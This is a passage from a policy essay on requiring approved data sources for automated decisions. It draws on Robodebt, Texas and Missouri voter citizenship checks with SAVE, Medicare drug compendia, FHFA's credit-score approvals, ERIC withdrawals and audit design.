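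The duty is weak because it depends on a clerk noticing the error and taking the time to report it, when most of the benefit goes to other agencies. The Netherlands Court of Audit reviewed the system in 2014 and 2019 and found both times that citizens struggled to get mistakes corrected. In 2021 the government opened a national contact point for people with errors in official records.

An error in a register can also spread faster than anyone can correct it. In *Romet v. the Netherlands* (2012), a man had reported his driving licence stolen in 1995, and other people used it to register 1,737 vehicles in his name. He received tax bills and fines for them, and lost his welfare benefits because somebody with so many cars appeared to have money. Each office was relying on the official vehicle register, which is now one of the country's ten base registers. The European Court of Human Rights held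 that the Netherlands had violated his right to private life, because the authorities could have invalidated the licence as soon as he reported the theft.

Correcting the register today would stop new tax bills, but it wouldn't by itself reverse the benefit decision, which a separate office made. Rik Peeters and Arjan Widlak described a related problem in *The digital cage* (2018), a study of the population register. People who couldn't meet the register's address rules lost access to other services that required registration.

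The duty to report doubts also doesn't extend to lists that agencies compile for themselves. The Dutch tax administration kept a list of more than 270,000 people with possible signs of fraud, most of whom didn't know they were on it. Some of the entries were wrong or out of date. In 2022 the country's privacy regulator fined the tax administration €3.7 million over the list.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong even though its official data were mostly accurate. Centrelink, the welfare agency, based benefits on people's earnings in each fortnight. The tax office had employers' reports of what they paid those people over a longer period, typically a year. From 2016, Centrelink's software compared the two and, when they didn't match, could divide the annual figure by 26 and treat the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

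Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. To keep the sums simple, say the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She earns nothing while unemployed, so she correctly receives A$600 in each of those 13 fortnights.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
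| Benefit due each fortnight | A$600 | A$150 |
| Apparent overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The debt is entirely false even though the tax office's annual figure of A$26,000 is correct. An approver could correctly have certified the tax data for checking annual income, but the data doesn't show what she earned in any given fortnight.

Under the scheme, people then had to disprove the debt themselves. Centrelink wrote to them asking them to confirm the tax office's figure or supply details, which could mean finding payslips several years old. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, Centrelink relied on the average and often added a 10 percent penalty. At its peak, the automated system sent out about 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of discrepancies Centrelink staff had looked into each year before the change.

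Some people appealed and won. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard the first appeals, ruled in several cases that an average couldn't prove a debt. The government neither challenged these rulings in a higher court nor changed its method. Because that level of the tribunal didn't publish its decisions, other people with the same kind of debt had no way to learn of them.

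The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019 and conceded a test case in the Federal Court days later. In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class-action settlement and said the government had unlawfully raised A$1.76 billion in debts against about 433,000 people. A royal commission, the most formal kind of Australian public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023.

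A right of appeal that corrects one debt at a time is a poor safeguard against a faulty method. When an appeal body finds that a source doesn't support the conclusion drawn from it, a certified-source requirement should make the deployer either appeal the ruling or stop drawing that conclusion in all cases. It should also require that the ruling go to the approver.

### How states treated flagged voters

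States that checked their voter rolls with SAVE had to choose what to do with the people it flagged, some of whom were citizens.

Texas put the burden on the voter. According to the Texas Secretary of State's *Texas Completes Citizenship Verifications in the SAVE Database* (2025), counties would investigate the 2,724 flagged people and send them notices. Anyone who didn't reply within 30 days would lose their registration, but could be reinstated immediately by showing proof of citizenship at an election office or polling place.

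The investigations went badly. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune found that some counties waited for instructions, some only sent letters, and some chose not to remove people who didn't answer. In The Gilmer Mirror's *Legal ruling blocking Trump hunt for noncitizen voters may not help those* (2026), the head of the county officials' association estimated that smaller counties had removed 75 to 80 percent of the people on their lists for not replying. Nobody has published the total number of people removed.

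Failing to answer a notice is weak evidence that someone is not a citizen, just as Wisconsin's unanswered postcards were weak evidence that voters had moved. Nel, the Texas voter who had become a citizen through his parents, mistook his letter for junk mail. He told Associated Press reporter Hanna (2026), in *Critics fear a midterm purge as the Trump administration promotes program*, that he missed the deadline because he was waiting for a new passport. The State Department had issued his previous passport, which had expired. His county temporarily cancelled his registration.

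Texas also had evidence it didn't use. Its licensing agency keeps copies of the documents people show to prove citizenship or lawful residence. The Fulcrum reported that, according to officials in 11 counties, at least 218 of the flagged voters had registered through that agency. The Secretary of State's office sent out the names without checking them against these records because, its spokesperson said, it isn't an investigative agency.

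Texas asked for the comparison with licence records on 4 May 2026 and had the results on 16 June, according to The Fulcrum's *Texas Confirms Some Flagged As Potential Noncitizens on Voter Rolls Had Provided*. At the end of July, it told counties to reinstate voters whose proof was on file, without requiring those voters to do anything, as Contreras (2026) reports in *Texas finds some registered voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens*. The check took six weeks. If the state had asked for it before sending out the lists in October 2025, those voters need not have received letters. The state's elections director also said that most of SAVE's results agreed with the licence records, which counts in the tool's favour and would also have been useful to know in October.

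Licence records, like SAVE, are much better at confirming that someone is a citizen than at showing that she isn't. In 2019 Texas listed about 98,000 people as possible noncitizens because they had shown noncitizen papers when they got a licence. The Texas Tribune's *Texas counties removed 14 voters from the rolls in citizenship review* (2019) reported that at least 25,000 were on the list by mistake because of a mix-up between two state offices. Many others had probably become citizens since getting their licences.

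Requiring two sources may help less when both can contain the same outdated information. Under an earlier Mississippi law, described by the ACLU of Mississippi (2026), registrars checked applicants against state licence records, ran anyone who looked like a noncitizen through SAVE, and took the next step only if both flagged the applicant. That is better than relying on either source alone. But a citizen who got her licence and Social Security number when she was a green-card holder can look like a noncitizen in both, so the second flag may only repeat the first error.

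In November 2025 Missouri told counties to make flagged voters temporarily unable to vote while the state checked the results. The clerk of Boone County found that the second person on her list had registered at his naturalisation ceremony, with help from her staff. St. Louis's election board left its voters' status alone on its lawyer's advice, and about 70 clerks from both parties wrote to the state's House speaker that there were better methods. In January the state sent out much shorter lists and had counties restore the status of voters no longer listed. Asked about barring voters before verifying the flags, Missouri's Secretary of State said that was a "good point".

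The Missouri Secretary of State's later letter to the remaining voters, the *Confirmation Notice*, is much fairer. The state names the databases it used and admits they may be out of date. It gives people 90 days to reply, accepts a signed statement of citizenship, explains how to correct the federal record, and tells voters they have a right to a hearing. However, it doesn't tell the voter which database failed to confirm her, so she may not know which record to correct.

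Accepting a signature suits this kind of error. Most states already register people on a sworn statement of citizenship, and lying on it is a crime. A second form with boxes for "citizen" and "cancel my registration" would find people like the 14 whom Denton County registered by mistake, without requiring documents from everyone else. It wouldn't stop someone who is willing to lie on both forms.

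| State | What happens to a flagged voter | Time to respond | What restores or keeps the registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Notice, then cancellation if she doesn't reply | 30 days | Proof of citizenship |
| Missouri, November 2025 | Suspension while the state checks | None stated | The state's own review |
| Missouri, later letter | Notice, then referral to the local election authority | 90 days | Proof or a signed statement |
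| Kansas | Registration held "in suspense"; she can vote, but the ballot might not count | Until the county settles the case | The county's decision |
| North Carolina | Hearing before any cancellation | Until the hearing | The hearing's outcome |
| Ohio | Prompt cancellation | None before cancellation | Proof of citizenship |
| Virginia, 2024 | Notice, then removal | 14 days | A signed statement |

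The Virginia entry comes from KSL's *US Supreme Court revives Virginia's voter roll purge of 1,600 purported noncitizens*, and the Kansas, North Carolina and Ohio entries come from Hanna. Ohio's Secretary of State told Hanna that voting rights there are safe because proof of citizenship immediately restores a registration. This gives some protection to voters who know about the cancellation and have their papers to hand, but a voter who learns of it at the polling place, with her naturalisation certificate at home, may lose her vote in that election.

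The federal ban on systematic removals in the 90 days before an election closes less of this gap than it seems to. The Texas Secretary of State's *Voter Registration List Maintenance* (2026) told counties that the ban began on 5 August, but that if they had sent a citizenship notice before then, they could still cancel the registration when the notice's 30 days ran out. A voter who received a notice dated 20 July could therefore lose her registration on 19 August, two weeks into the ban.

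### A public register with gaps

People can't challenge a data source that nobody discloses. Canada's federal government published its first register of AI systems in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. About 100 (24.4 percent) didn't specify data practices. Others gave only a phrase such as "internal documents", with no information on where the documents came from or who looked after them. The entries came from 42 of the government's more than 200 organisations.

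Only 21.4 percent of the systems use personal information, and 86 percent serve staff inside the government, so many of the incomplete entries concern tools that summarise meetings or search documents. The researchers studied the register entries and didn't inspect the systems, so a department may know its sources even if its entry doesn't describe them. But some of the tools do affect individual cases, including a border-agency tool that draws on 28 banks of personal data, the most in the register.

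Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability". A traveller who read even a complete entry would learn only that the border agency uses a tool of this kind, not whether it flagged her or which of the 28 data banks was wrong. A public register helps journalists and auditors find systems worth examining, but the person affected needs a notice about her own case.

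### When an official stamp discourages checking

Certifying a source may make its errors harder to correct. An officer who would question a data broker's record may accept the same record from a government database, assuming that someone else has already checked it. This assumption feels more reasonable when the source is usually reliable.

There is good evidence that people also defer too readily to computer predictions. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people often followed a model's recommendation even when it was wrong. Explanations made them more likely to accept it, whether or not it was correct. These studies concern predictions, and people may defer even more to official records. Sargeant and colleagues favour showing reviewers a warning beside uncertain results, mostly on legal grounds, but say it is unclear whether such warnings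 improve decisions.

SAVE's own history is more direct evidence. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2017 that most agencies that SAVE prompted to request a manual check between 2012 and 2016 hadn't completed the extra steps. *Time to Reboot the DHS SAVE System*, from the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA), reports that 14 percent never did so and 57 percent failed to at least half the time. Most were benefit agencies using the older system. The privacy group EPIC (2025) argued in its lawsuit over the overhauled version that election officials weren't uniformly diligent in correcting the federal government's errors either.

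Checking every record can introduce more errors than it corrects. Suppose an approved source is right about 99 percent of people, and a reviewer catches half of its errors but wrongly overturns one correct record in 20. Across 10,000 records, the reviewer would fix 50 and spoil 495. If the reviewer saw only 1,000 disputed records, 400 of them wrong, she would fix 200 and spoil 30. Some deference to a good source is therefore right, and records should be checked when they are about to harm someone or when the person they describe has disputed them.

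The Privacy Act's rules on computer matching already bar an agency from cutting off or refusing a federal benefit because of a match until it has independently verified the information, told the person what it found, and given them time to contest it, by default 30 days. For income, the agency must confirm the amount, whether the person had access to it, and when they had it. Robodebt's averages would have failed the check on timing. Congress wrote the rule for benefit programmes, so it is unclear whether it also covers voter checks. Agencies can waive verification for some matches of benefit payments when they have high confidence in the data, which allows them to defer to it without checking.

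The standard of independence should be the same as in the accuracy tests, so running a voter through SAVE a second time doesn't count as an independent check. An auditor can measure reviewers' deference by slipping records with known errors into their ordinary work. If reviewers catch only 5 of 100 such records, their review adds very little.

### What the rule should require

Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, propose that a notice should let the person understand how the agency reached its decision and what she must present to contest it. Because the lender's log links each reason to a record, it could write Dana a notice that includes:

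- the $3,000 entry, the bureau that supplied it, and the date somebody last confirmed it;
- whether the lender would have approved her without it;
- who can correct the entry, and by when they must answer;
- what the lender will accept in the meantime, such as her receipt;
- how to reach a reviewer who didn't take part in the refusal.

Landau and colleagues add that the person appealing must be able to raise relevant facts that the automated process never considered. This matters under a certified-source requirement because an appeal limited to approved sources would only repeat the first decision. They also say that companies shouldn't be able to use trade secrecy to block a challenge. SCHUFA invoked trade secrecy when OQ asked how it had calculated the score.

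While a dispute is open, the deployer shouldn't use the disputed record against the person. Some people would dispute genuine debts to hide them until a loan comes through, and lenders will object to the rule for that reason. The law already lets bureaus dismiss frivolous disputes. The rule could also require a signed statement or some evidence before a record is suspended, and limit the suspension to 30 days. A voter would stay on the roll with a full ballot until someone has proved that she is ineligible, since a few weeks' delay in removing someone who is does very little harm.

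Once the source corrects the record, it should notify everyone who received the old version so that they can reopen the affected cases, including Dana's, without requiring a new application.

The number of disputes is a poor measure of whether notice, correction and appeal work. Landau and colleagues rightly suggest that a high rate of challenges may reveal a flawed system, but a low rate may mean only that people mistook the notices for junk mail. Low-income people find it hardest to contest a decision, so errors in their cases are the most likely to be missing from the count. An auditor should therefore draw a random sample of refusals that nobody disputed and verify the records behind them. If 10 percent of those refusals rest on a wrong record, the notices are failing, however quickly the deployer resolves the disputes it receives.

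## Choosing the approver and guarding against capture

An auditor can report a certified source that is wrong too often, but only the approver can take it off the list, and the approver may have reasons not to. Economists call it capture when a regulator's decisions come to serve the firms it regulates, or the politicians who control it, at the expense of the people the rule was meant to protect.

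### Two routes and a bias

Approval is valuable to a supplier because every deployer must buy from an approved source. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for this kind of benefit. Suppliers can afford to lobby the approver, and they know their data far better than the approver does. A borrower may pay a few dollars more for a loan as a result, but is unlikely to attend a hearing about it.

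The government that appoints the approver can cut her budget, replace her or rewrite her criteria, so it doesn't need to win her favor. It also owns many of the sources she has to judge. USCIS, for example, sets the accuracy target for its own SAVE system and lowered that target this year.

Even an approver whom nobody pressures is biased toward rejecting sources, because approving a bad one harms people and draws news coverage, while the people hurt when she rejects a good one rarely know it.

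Suppose a source has a probability *p* of being bad. Admitting it does harm *L* if it is bad and good *G* if it is sound. Admitting it is worthwhile on average if

*p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If *G* and *L* are equal, the approver should admit any source that is more likely sound than not. But if she feels the harm from a bad source ten times as keenly as the loss of a good one, the highest chance of a source being bad that she will accept falls to *G* / (*G* + 10*L*), or about 9 percent. She will then reject a source with a 20 percent chance of being bad, although admitting it would help people on average.

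Pressure from suppliers doesn't cancel out the approver's caution. A credit bureau can pay for years of argument with a reluctant approver, but tenants who want their rent receipts accepted can't, so the same approver can be too lenient with the bureau and too strict with the tenants.

### Medicare's drug reference books

American doctors often prescribe cancer drugs for uses that the FDA hasn't approved, known as off-label uses. *Time from US Food and Drug Administration approval to publication of data* (Lammers, Wang and colleagues, 2017) cites estimates that such uses make up 30 percent of cancer drug use and cost nearly $5 billion in 2010. Under a 1993 law, Medicare must pay for an off-label use if one of several listed reference books, called compendia, supports it. Private publishers and medical organisations write the books, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the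 agency that runs Medicare, decides which ones are on the list.

There is a good case for this arrangement. A company that already sells a drug for one cancer has little reason to pay for a trial in a rarer one, and a patient with the rarer cancer can't wait years for someone else to run one.

The listing process is fairly open. According to Pink Sheet's *CMS modifies anti-cancer compendia rules*, CMS opens a 30-day window every 15 January for requests to add or remove a book, then posts the requests for another 30 days of public comment. It judges books against characteristics that an advisory committee drew up in 2006. CMS's list of these includes broad coverage, a detailed description of the evidence and quick processing of applications.

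CMS's list of compendia shifts drug companies' pressure to the compendia's editors. *Off-Label Promotion, On-Target Sales*, a 2008 article on drug marketing, reports that companies may assign an employee to manage relations with a compendium's staff. The pharmacists who write the entries are busy and usually welcome a prepared packet of articles, and the company's claims may pass directly into the entry. The company doesn't pay for the listing, but the article found that insurers follow the compendia, so a new entry brings new sales.

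When CMS was considering new compendia in 2008, the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists wrote to it about press reports that one candidate, DrugDex, had industry ties. Drug Topics' *CMS recognizes NCCN compendium* reports that DrugDex's publisher denied the charges and said its conflict-of-interest policy met industry standards. The society also had an interest in the outcome, because it publishes a rival compendium. CMS listed DrugDex despite the concerns the society had raised.

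Congress responded to such worries in 2008 by requiring every listed book, from January 2010, to have a public process for evaluating treatments and identifying conflicts of interest. Disclosure doesn't remove the conflicts, though. Aaron Mitchell and colleagues reported in *JAMA Oncology* in 2016 that 86 percent of the people who wrote four major guidelines for the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), whose compendium is on the list, had financial ties to industry. The network can fairly answer that companies hire the specialists who know most about their drugs, and that a panel without them would know less.

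The drug compendia don't agree very well, which suggests that their editors are not all reading the same evidence in the same way. A 2009 review in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, led by Amy Abernethy, found that compendia cited little current evidence and lacked systematic methods for updating their entries. *The Off-Label Use of Antineoplastics in Oncology Is Limited* examined 114 off-label drug combinations in use at one university hospital. The NCCN's compendium had no entry for 26 of them, and Micromedex, which includes DrugDex, had none for 39. The missing combinations were mostly rarer ones, accounting for 11 and 20 percent of the treatments given, respectively.

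The number of combinations without enough support depends heavily on the rule for combining sources. It is at most 26 if one book's support is enough and at least 39 if both books must agree. Medicare uses the looser rule and normally accepts a single supporting entry unless another listed book marks the use as not indicated, so a company needs to persuade only one set of editors.

*Tertiary drug information sources for treatment and prevention of COVID-19* compared five drug references, four of which are on Medicare's cancer list. The references agreed moderately on which of 46 medicines to cover, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. All of one reference's recommendations favoured use, compared with only 44 percent of another's. For the 13 medicines that all five covered, only 4 of 65 recommendations were against use, so the veto in Medicare's rule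 may seldom apply.

None of this proves that companies bought any entry. Editors who work at different speeds and set different standards would disagree as well.

### Credit scores for American mortgages

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies under government control, buy a large share of American mortgages from lenders. For nearly 20 years they accepted only one credit score, Fair Isaac's Classic FICO, so a lender that wanted to sell them its loans had to buy that score.

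Congress passed a law in 2018 to open this up. If Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac requires a score, it must now be one that they have tested and approved, under rules set by their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA). The process is in FHFA's *Validation and Approval of Credit Score Models* (2019):

1. The two companies publish a call for applications, with their criteria.
2. They check that each application is complete. The developer has to show that lenders already use its score.
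3. They test the score's accuracy, reliability and integrity by itself.
4. They assess its effects inside their own systems, including on costs, competition, fair lending and access to credit.
5. FHFA approves or rejects their proposed decision within 45 days.

The main dispute was over VantageScore, a rival to FICO that the three national credit bureaus own jointly. The bureaus also own the data behind every score and sell FICO's scores to lenders. FHFA first proposed to bar any developer that shared an owner with a data supplier, because the bureaus could use their position to favour their own product. Supporters of the ban wanted scores judged on merit, without one competitor controlling the data and distribution. Opponents replied that antitrust law already dealt with such abuse and that the ban would protect FICO, although Congress had passed the law FHFA was implementing to give FICO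 competition. FHFA dropped the ban and made ownership a factor to weigh in the fourth step.

That was probably right, since a strict rule against conflicts of interest would have left the market with one seller. But it also meant admitting a score whose owners control the data its competitors use.

Several commenters warned FHFA that the accuracy test tends to make new scores look better than old ones even when they aren't. This is probably because companies can test scores only on loans that lenders made, and lenders used the old score to choose those loans. An applicant with a low old score got a loan only if something else about her looked good, so the old score predicts default less well among borrowers than it would among all applicants. For later rounds, FHFA required a new score to be more accurate than the one in use, which offsets some of this advantage.

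FHFA approved two scores, VantageScore 4.0 and the newer FICO 10T, in October 2022. Both count rent payments that appear in the credit file, so Dana's nine years of payments could help her if somebody had reported them. FHFA originally planned for lenders to supply both scores with every loan. According to FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026), the agency postponed that plan and in 2025 decided to let lenders choose between VantageScore 4.0 and Classic FICO. The first lenders could use VantageScore in spring 2026, eight years after the law, and all approved lenders could from September.

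Meanwhile, FICO's price rose steeply. The table's figures come from HousingWire's *It's official* and, for 2026, Consumer Finance Monitor's *Senator Hawley investigating FICO credit score pricing practices* (2026).

| Year | FICO's charge per mortgage score |
|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.60 |
| 2023 | $0.60 to $2.75, depending on the lender |
| 2024 | $3.50 |
| 2025 | $4.95 |
| 2026 | $10.00 |

Lenders usually buy three scores per borrower, so the charge went from $1.80 to $30. Senator Josh Hawley, who is investigating the increases, says the requirement to use FICO "cemented" the company's dominance. FICO said its 2025 price was about 15 percent of what lenders paid for the bundle of reports and scores, with the bureaus and resellers keeping the rest, and that its share of average closing costs was roughly 0.2 percent. At $30, it would be 0.5 percent of the $6,000 average. That is still small for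 someone who gets the loan, but many applicants pay for several sets of scores and never buy a house.

FICO has since offered an alternative of $4.95 per score plus a fee tied to loans that go through. Equifax (2025), one of VantageScore's three owners, called the 2026 changes an example of "monopoly pricing power".

*VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports company figures showing that VantageScore accounted for more than 20 percent of the mortgages securitised in October, up from 5 percent in September. In late October, FICO said it would hold its price at $10 for lenders in its preferred programme and include FICO 10T in the bundle. The price had risen four years in a row, so this is decent evidence that a second approved source restrains prices, though a Senate investigation and a hostile regulator may also have helped.

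The regulator's hostility is also a concern. *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026) quotes FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, promising to stop "abusive monopolies" in the mortgage market. The complaint may be fair, but an approver who campaigns against one applicant will struggle to convince others that both applicants face the same standard.

She may also be too generous to VantageScore. Until October, lenders had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before pricing a loan. Now the same price table applies to both scores. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. A lender that can see both scores will use the higher one.

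Using the higher of two credit scores inflates scores even if the two are equally good. Suppose each score equals the borrower's true score plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20 points. The higher score will exceed the true score by 20/√π, or about 11 points, on average. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would price the typical loan as though the borrower's true score were 11 points higher. Commenters warned in 2019 that allowing a choice of scores would lead to this kind of selection. FHFA says it will develop safeguards as appropriate.

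A second score that reaches the market later is at a disadvantage. Baynes (2026) reports in *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement* that FHFA plans to pilot FICO 10T in December 2027 and open it to general use in September 2028, when Classic FICO retires. FICO 10T was approved on the same day as VantageScore 4.0 but will reach the market two years after it.

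The requirement that lenders use three credit reports also benefits the bureaus that supply them. FHFA said in 2022 that lenders could use two bureaus' reports instead without adding risk, and in October 2026 the change was still under consideration. The bureaus' trade association calls three reports critical to the industry's safety. It has an interest in keeping the requirement, but a third score does protect borrowers from one bureau's coding error.

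### The federal citizenship lists

In March 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that would turn federal citizenship data into something close to an official source for elections. According to *Supreme Court allows Trump voting executive order to move forward pending challenges* (Bomboy, 2026), the order directs DHS to compile a "State Citizenship List" for each state from naturalisation records, Social Security data, SAVE and other federal databases. It tells the Attorney General to prioritise investigating officials who issue federal ballots to ineligible people, and the Postal Service to start making rules that limit mail ballots to people on state-specific lists.

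The order's defenders point out that the federal government holds the naturalisation records and the states don't. Jason Snead of the Honest Elections Project told Lucas (2026) in *Will Supreme Court Ruling Make It Harder for Noncitizens to Vote?* that the government doesn't want to be complicit in fraud by sending mail ballots to noncitizens. States also don't have to use the lists.

A county clerk may ignore the list, but the order's second part could make that less reassuring, because the department that prosecutes clerks belongs to the same government that compiled the list. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that the administration could treat a refusal to use a list as evidence of intent to break the law. WHYY's *'Pre-election chaos': Supreme Court lifts block on Trump mail ballot order* (2026) reports that the states said the lists would probably omit some eligible voters, including naturalised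 citizens. A list of confirmed citizens is riskier here than a list of suspected noncitizens, because it leaves out anyone without a usable record.

Judges have disagreed about when anyone may challenge the order:

- In June, Judge Indira Talwani in Massachusetts blocked key parts of it in a case brought by 23 states. A federal appeals court upheld that injunction in July. Axios' *Supreme Court upholds Trump's order to overhaul mail-in ballots* (2026) quotes the appeals court's concern about "unprecedented levels of involvement by federal officials" in state elections.
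- On 24 August the Supreme Court lifted the injunction by 6–3. It said the order was an internal directive that didn't yet harm the states, so they couldn't sue. It did not decide whether the lists are lawful.
- A separate injunction, which Talwani granted to voting-rights groups on 11 August, remained in force. It kept the Postal Service from applying its new rule to the November election. That rule required election offices to upload the names and addresses of people receiving mail ballots, though the Postal Service said it would not check anyone's citizenship.

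In September, Democrats accused DHS of continuing to compile voter citizenship lists without giving a court the updates it had ordered, according to *DHS ignored court by continuing work on voter citizenship lists without notice* (Hutzler, 2026). Hutzler writes for Democracy Docket, which a Democratic election lawyer founded.

Just before the election, another judge stopped a related effort, in which the Justice Department and DHS compared state voter rolls with federal databases and sent states the names of suspected noncitizens. The departments claimed to have found more than 20,000 in California and wanted those voters' ballots set aside, according to *Trump's DOJ Blocked From Sending 'Noncitizen' Voter Lists* (Matthews, 2026). Judge Tanya Chutkan ordered them to stop sending such lists to election officials but left states free to make individual queries through SAVE. She found that the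 government had probably broken federal privacy and rulemaking laws, according to *In victory for voters, judge orders Trump administration to stop challenging votes* (Knutson, 2026). The wider litigation over SAVE continues separately.

Nobody outside the government tested the citizenship lists' accuracy for this use before the president ordered them. Under a certified-source requirement, that test would come first if the approver were independent, but it might not happen at all if the approver answered to the president.

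### States leaving ERIC

Governments can also push a source out. Each state in ERIC, the voter-roll consortium, pays dues and appoints a member of the board. Between January 2022 and late 2023, nine states withdrew, all of them with Republicans running elections: Louisiana, Alabama, Florida, Missouri, West Virginia, Iowa, Ohio, Virginia and Texas. The departures followed a series of articles on a right-wing website that portrayed ERIC as a left-wing operation.

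Officials from states that left ERIC objected to a founder on its board whom they considered partisan, and to having to write to eligible residents who hadn't registered to vote. Some worried about how ERIC shared data with an outside research group. Several wanted to take the lists of movers and double voters without sending the mailings. ERIC removed the nonvoting board seats in March 2023 but didn't agree to let members choose which parts of the program to use, and more states left.

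Some of these were reasonable complaints about governance. A state may well not want to pay for letters to unregistered residents. But the mailings don't affect whether ERIC's matches are right. Ohio's Secretary of State had praised ERIC as a tool for catching people who vote in two states, only weeks before he withdrew Ohio from it. Researchers had found the real weakness, a higher error rate for minority voters in Wisconsin, but it played little part in the argument.

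The states that left then had to rebuild the data sharing they had given up. Ohio, Florida, West Virginia and others signed agreements to exchange data in pairs or small groups. Nine states would need 36 agreements to cover every pair among themselves, and they would still miss a voter who moved to Pennsylvania. ERIC also can no longer compare the rolls of the states that stayed with those of Texas or Florida.

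### The environmental agency's data rule

A neutral-sounding criterion can also be a way to favour certain results. In January 2021 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule on the studies behind its major regulations. Among studies of how people's health changes with their exposure to a pollutant, the agency was to give more weight to those whose underlying data outsiders could check.

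The rule's defenders had a good argument. Pollution limits cost companies and consumers billions of dollars, and the people who pay should be able to check the research that justifies the limits. Many published findings in psychology and medicine have failed when others tried to repeat them. The final rule was also milder than the 2018 proposal, since it gave studies with private data less weight rather than excluding them, and it let the agency's head make exceptions.

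The rule would have mostly affected studies of pollution and health, which often rely on medical records that researchers promised to keep private. The best known is Harvard's Six Cities study, which followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years and found a death rate 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. It helped justify national limits on fine particles. Under the rule, it could have counted for less because the researchers kept the medical records private. A political appointee could have decided which studies with private data to exempt.

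A federal court in Montana ruled within weeks that the EPA couldn't put the rule into effect immediately, and on 1 February 2021 it vacated the rule at the new administration's request. A May 2025 executive order on "gold standard science" revived the idea and directed agencies to publish the data behind influential scientific findings, with an exception for sensitive personal information.

Critics of the 2021 rule could point to the Six Cities data, which had already been checked without being published. In the late 1990s the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the car industry fund jointly, gave an independent team access to the confidential records, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the original results. An approver who wants verifiable data can demand this kind of access instead of publication.

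### Published criteria

Publishing the approval criteria in advance makes it easier to see when an approver departs from them. The US Treasury's Do Not Pay service lets federal agencies check whether a person has died or is barred from receiving money before they pay them. In 2013, the White House budget office issued guidance on adding databases to the service. The office would consider legal limits on sharing, privacy risks, the cost of access and whether the database was likely to reduce improper payments, and would give the public 30 days to comment. Commercial databases had to be accurate, current and complete enough to be fair to the people in them.

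There is some evidence about good data that Do Not Pay lacked, but very little about bad data that the criteria kept out. For years the service could use only a partial file of deaths, because the law reserved the Social Security Administration's full file for certain agencies. Congress gave the Treasury access for a three-year trial starting in December 2023, and the department said it prevented or recovered $31 million in the first five months. A statute had blocked access, so the criteria couldn't have produced that gain. Approvers should therefore publish a list of the useful sources they can't admit as well as those they reject, with an estimate of the losses from not having them. This would also counter their bias towards caution.

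Criteria about process also don't ensure that approved sources agree. Medicare's compendia all had to satisfy the same public standards, and their answers still differed. The mortgage regulator's approach is stronger because it includes a numerical accuracy test. India's published list of voter documents has no consistent criterion behind it.

### Several approvers

If several bodies can approve sources, a supplier or a politician has to win over more than one of them. This protection can be weaker than it looks. In the mortgage case, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac each assess a score separately, but FHFA can order them to reach the same decision. Investors wanted that because they trade the two companies' securities as equivalents.

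Suppliers will also shop for the easiest approver if they are free to choose. American regulators, for example, long relied on credit ratings from a few approved agencies, which bond issuers choose and pay. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two established agencies gave higher ratings that predicted default less well. Competition among approved sources may hold down prices, as it seems to have done with mortgage scores, but it may also lower standards.

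Requiring two approvers to agree avoids this, but then the more cautious approver decides each case. If each would independently admit 70 percent of sound sources, only 49 percent would get both approvals. A middle course is to have one body test accuracy and another decide on admission, and to publish the test results whatever the second body decides.

### Outside audits

The best evidence for any of these safeguards comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with more than 400 industrial plants, which normally hired and paid their own auditors. For a random half, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that these auditors were 80 percent less likely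 to record a plant as meeting the pollution limit when it didn't, and that the plants then cut their pollution.

Like a factory that hires its own smokestack tester, a data supplier that picks and pays its own tester will tend to pick a lenient one. The approver should assign the tester, collect the fee from all suppliers and repeat a share of the tests.

Outsiders can also audit the approver if they have the data. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have published historical VantageScore 4.0 scores for tens of millions of loans and, since July 2026, FICO 10T scores for loans going back to 2013. Any economist can now check whether FHFA was right that the new scores predict default better. But FHFA approved the scores in 2022, so the data came too late to affect its decision. An approver should release such data before deciding.

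### Expiry dates

If a source's approval has no expiry date, someone has to decide to remove it, and the approver who let it in has to acknowledge a mistake. FHFA first proposed taking new applications at least every seven years. Some commenters thought that was too slow to keep up with new technology, while others worried about the cost of frequent changes, since the industry may need 24 months to switch credit scores. FHFA decided instead to open a round of applications whenever it thinks one is necessary. This is more flexible, but it could also let another 20 years pass without a new score.

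CMS's handling of DrugDex shows how an open-ended approval can continue. When the book's publisher changed its name in 2012, it attested that its editorial and conflict-of-interest processes hadn't changed, and CMS's *Compendia 1861 (t)(2)* records that recognition continued on that basis. The name change was trivial, but CMS relied on the publisher's assurance about itself instead of a review.

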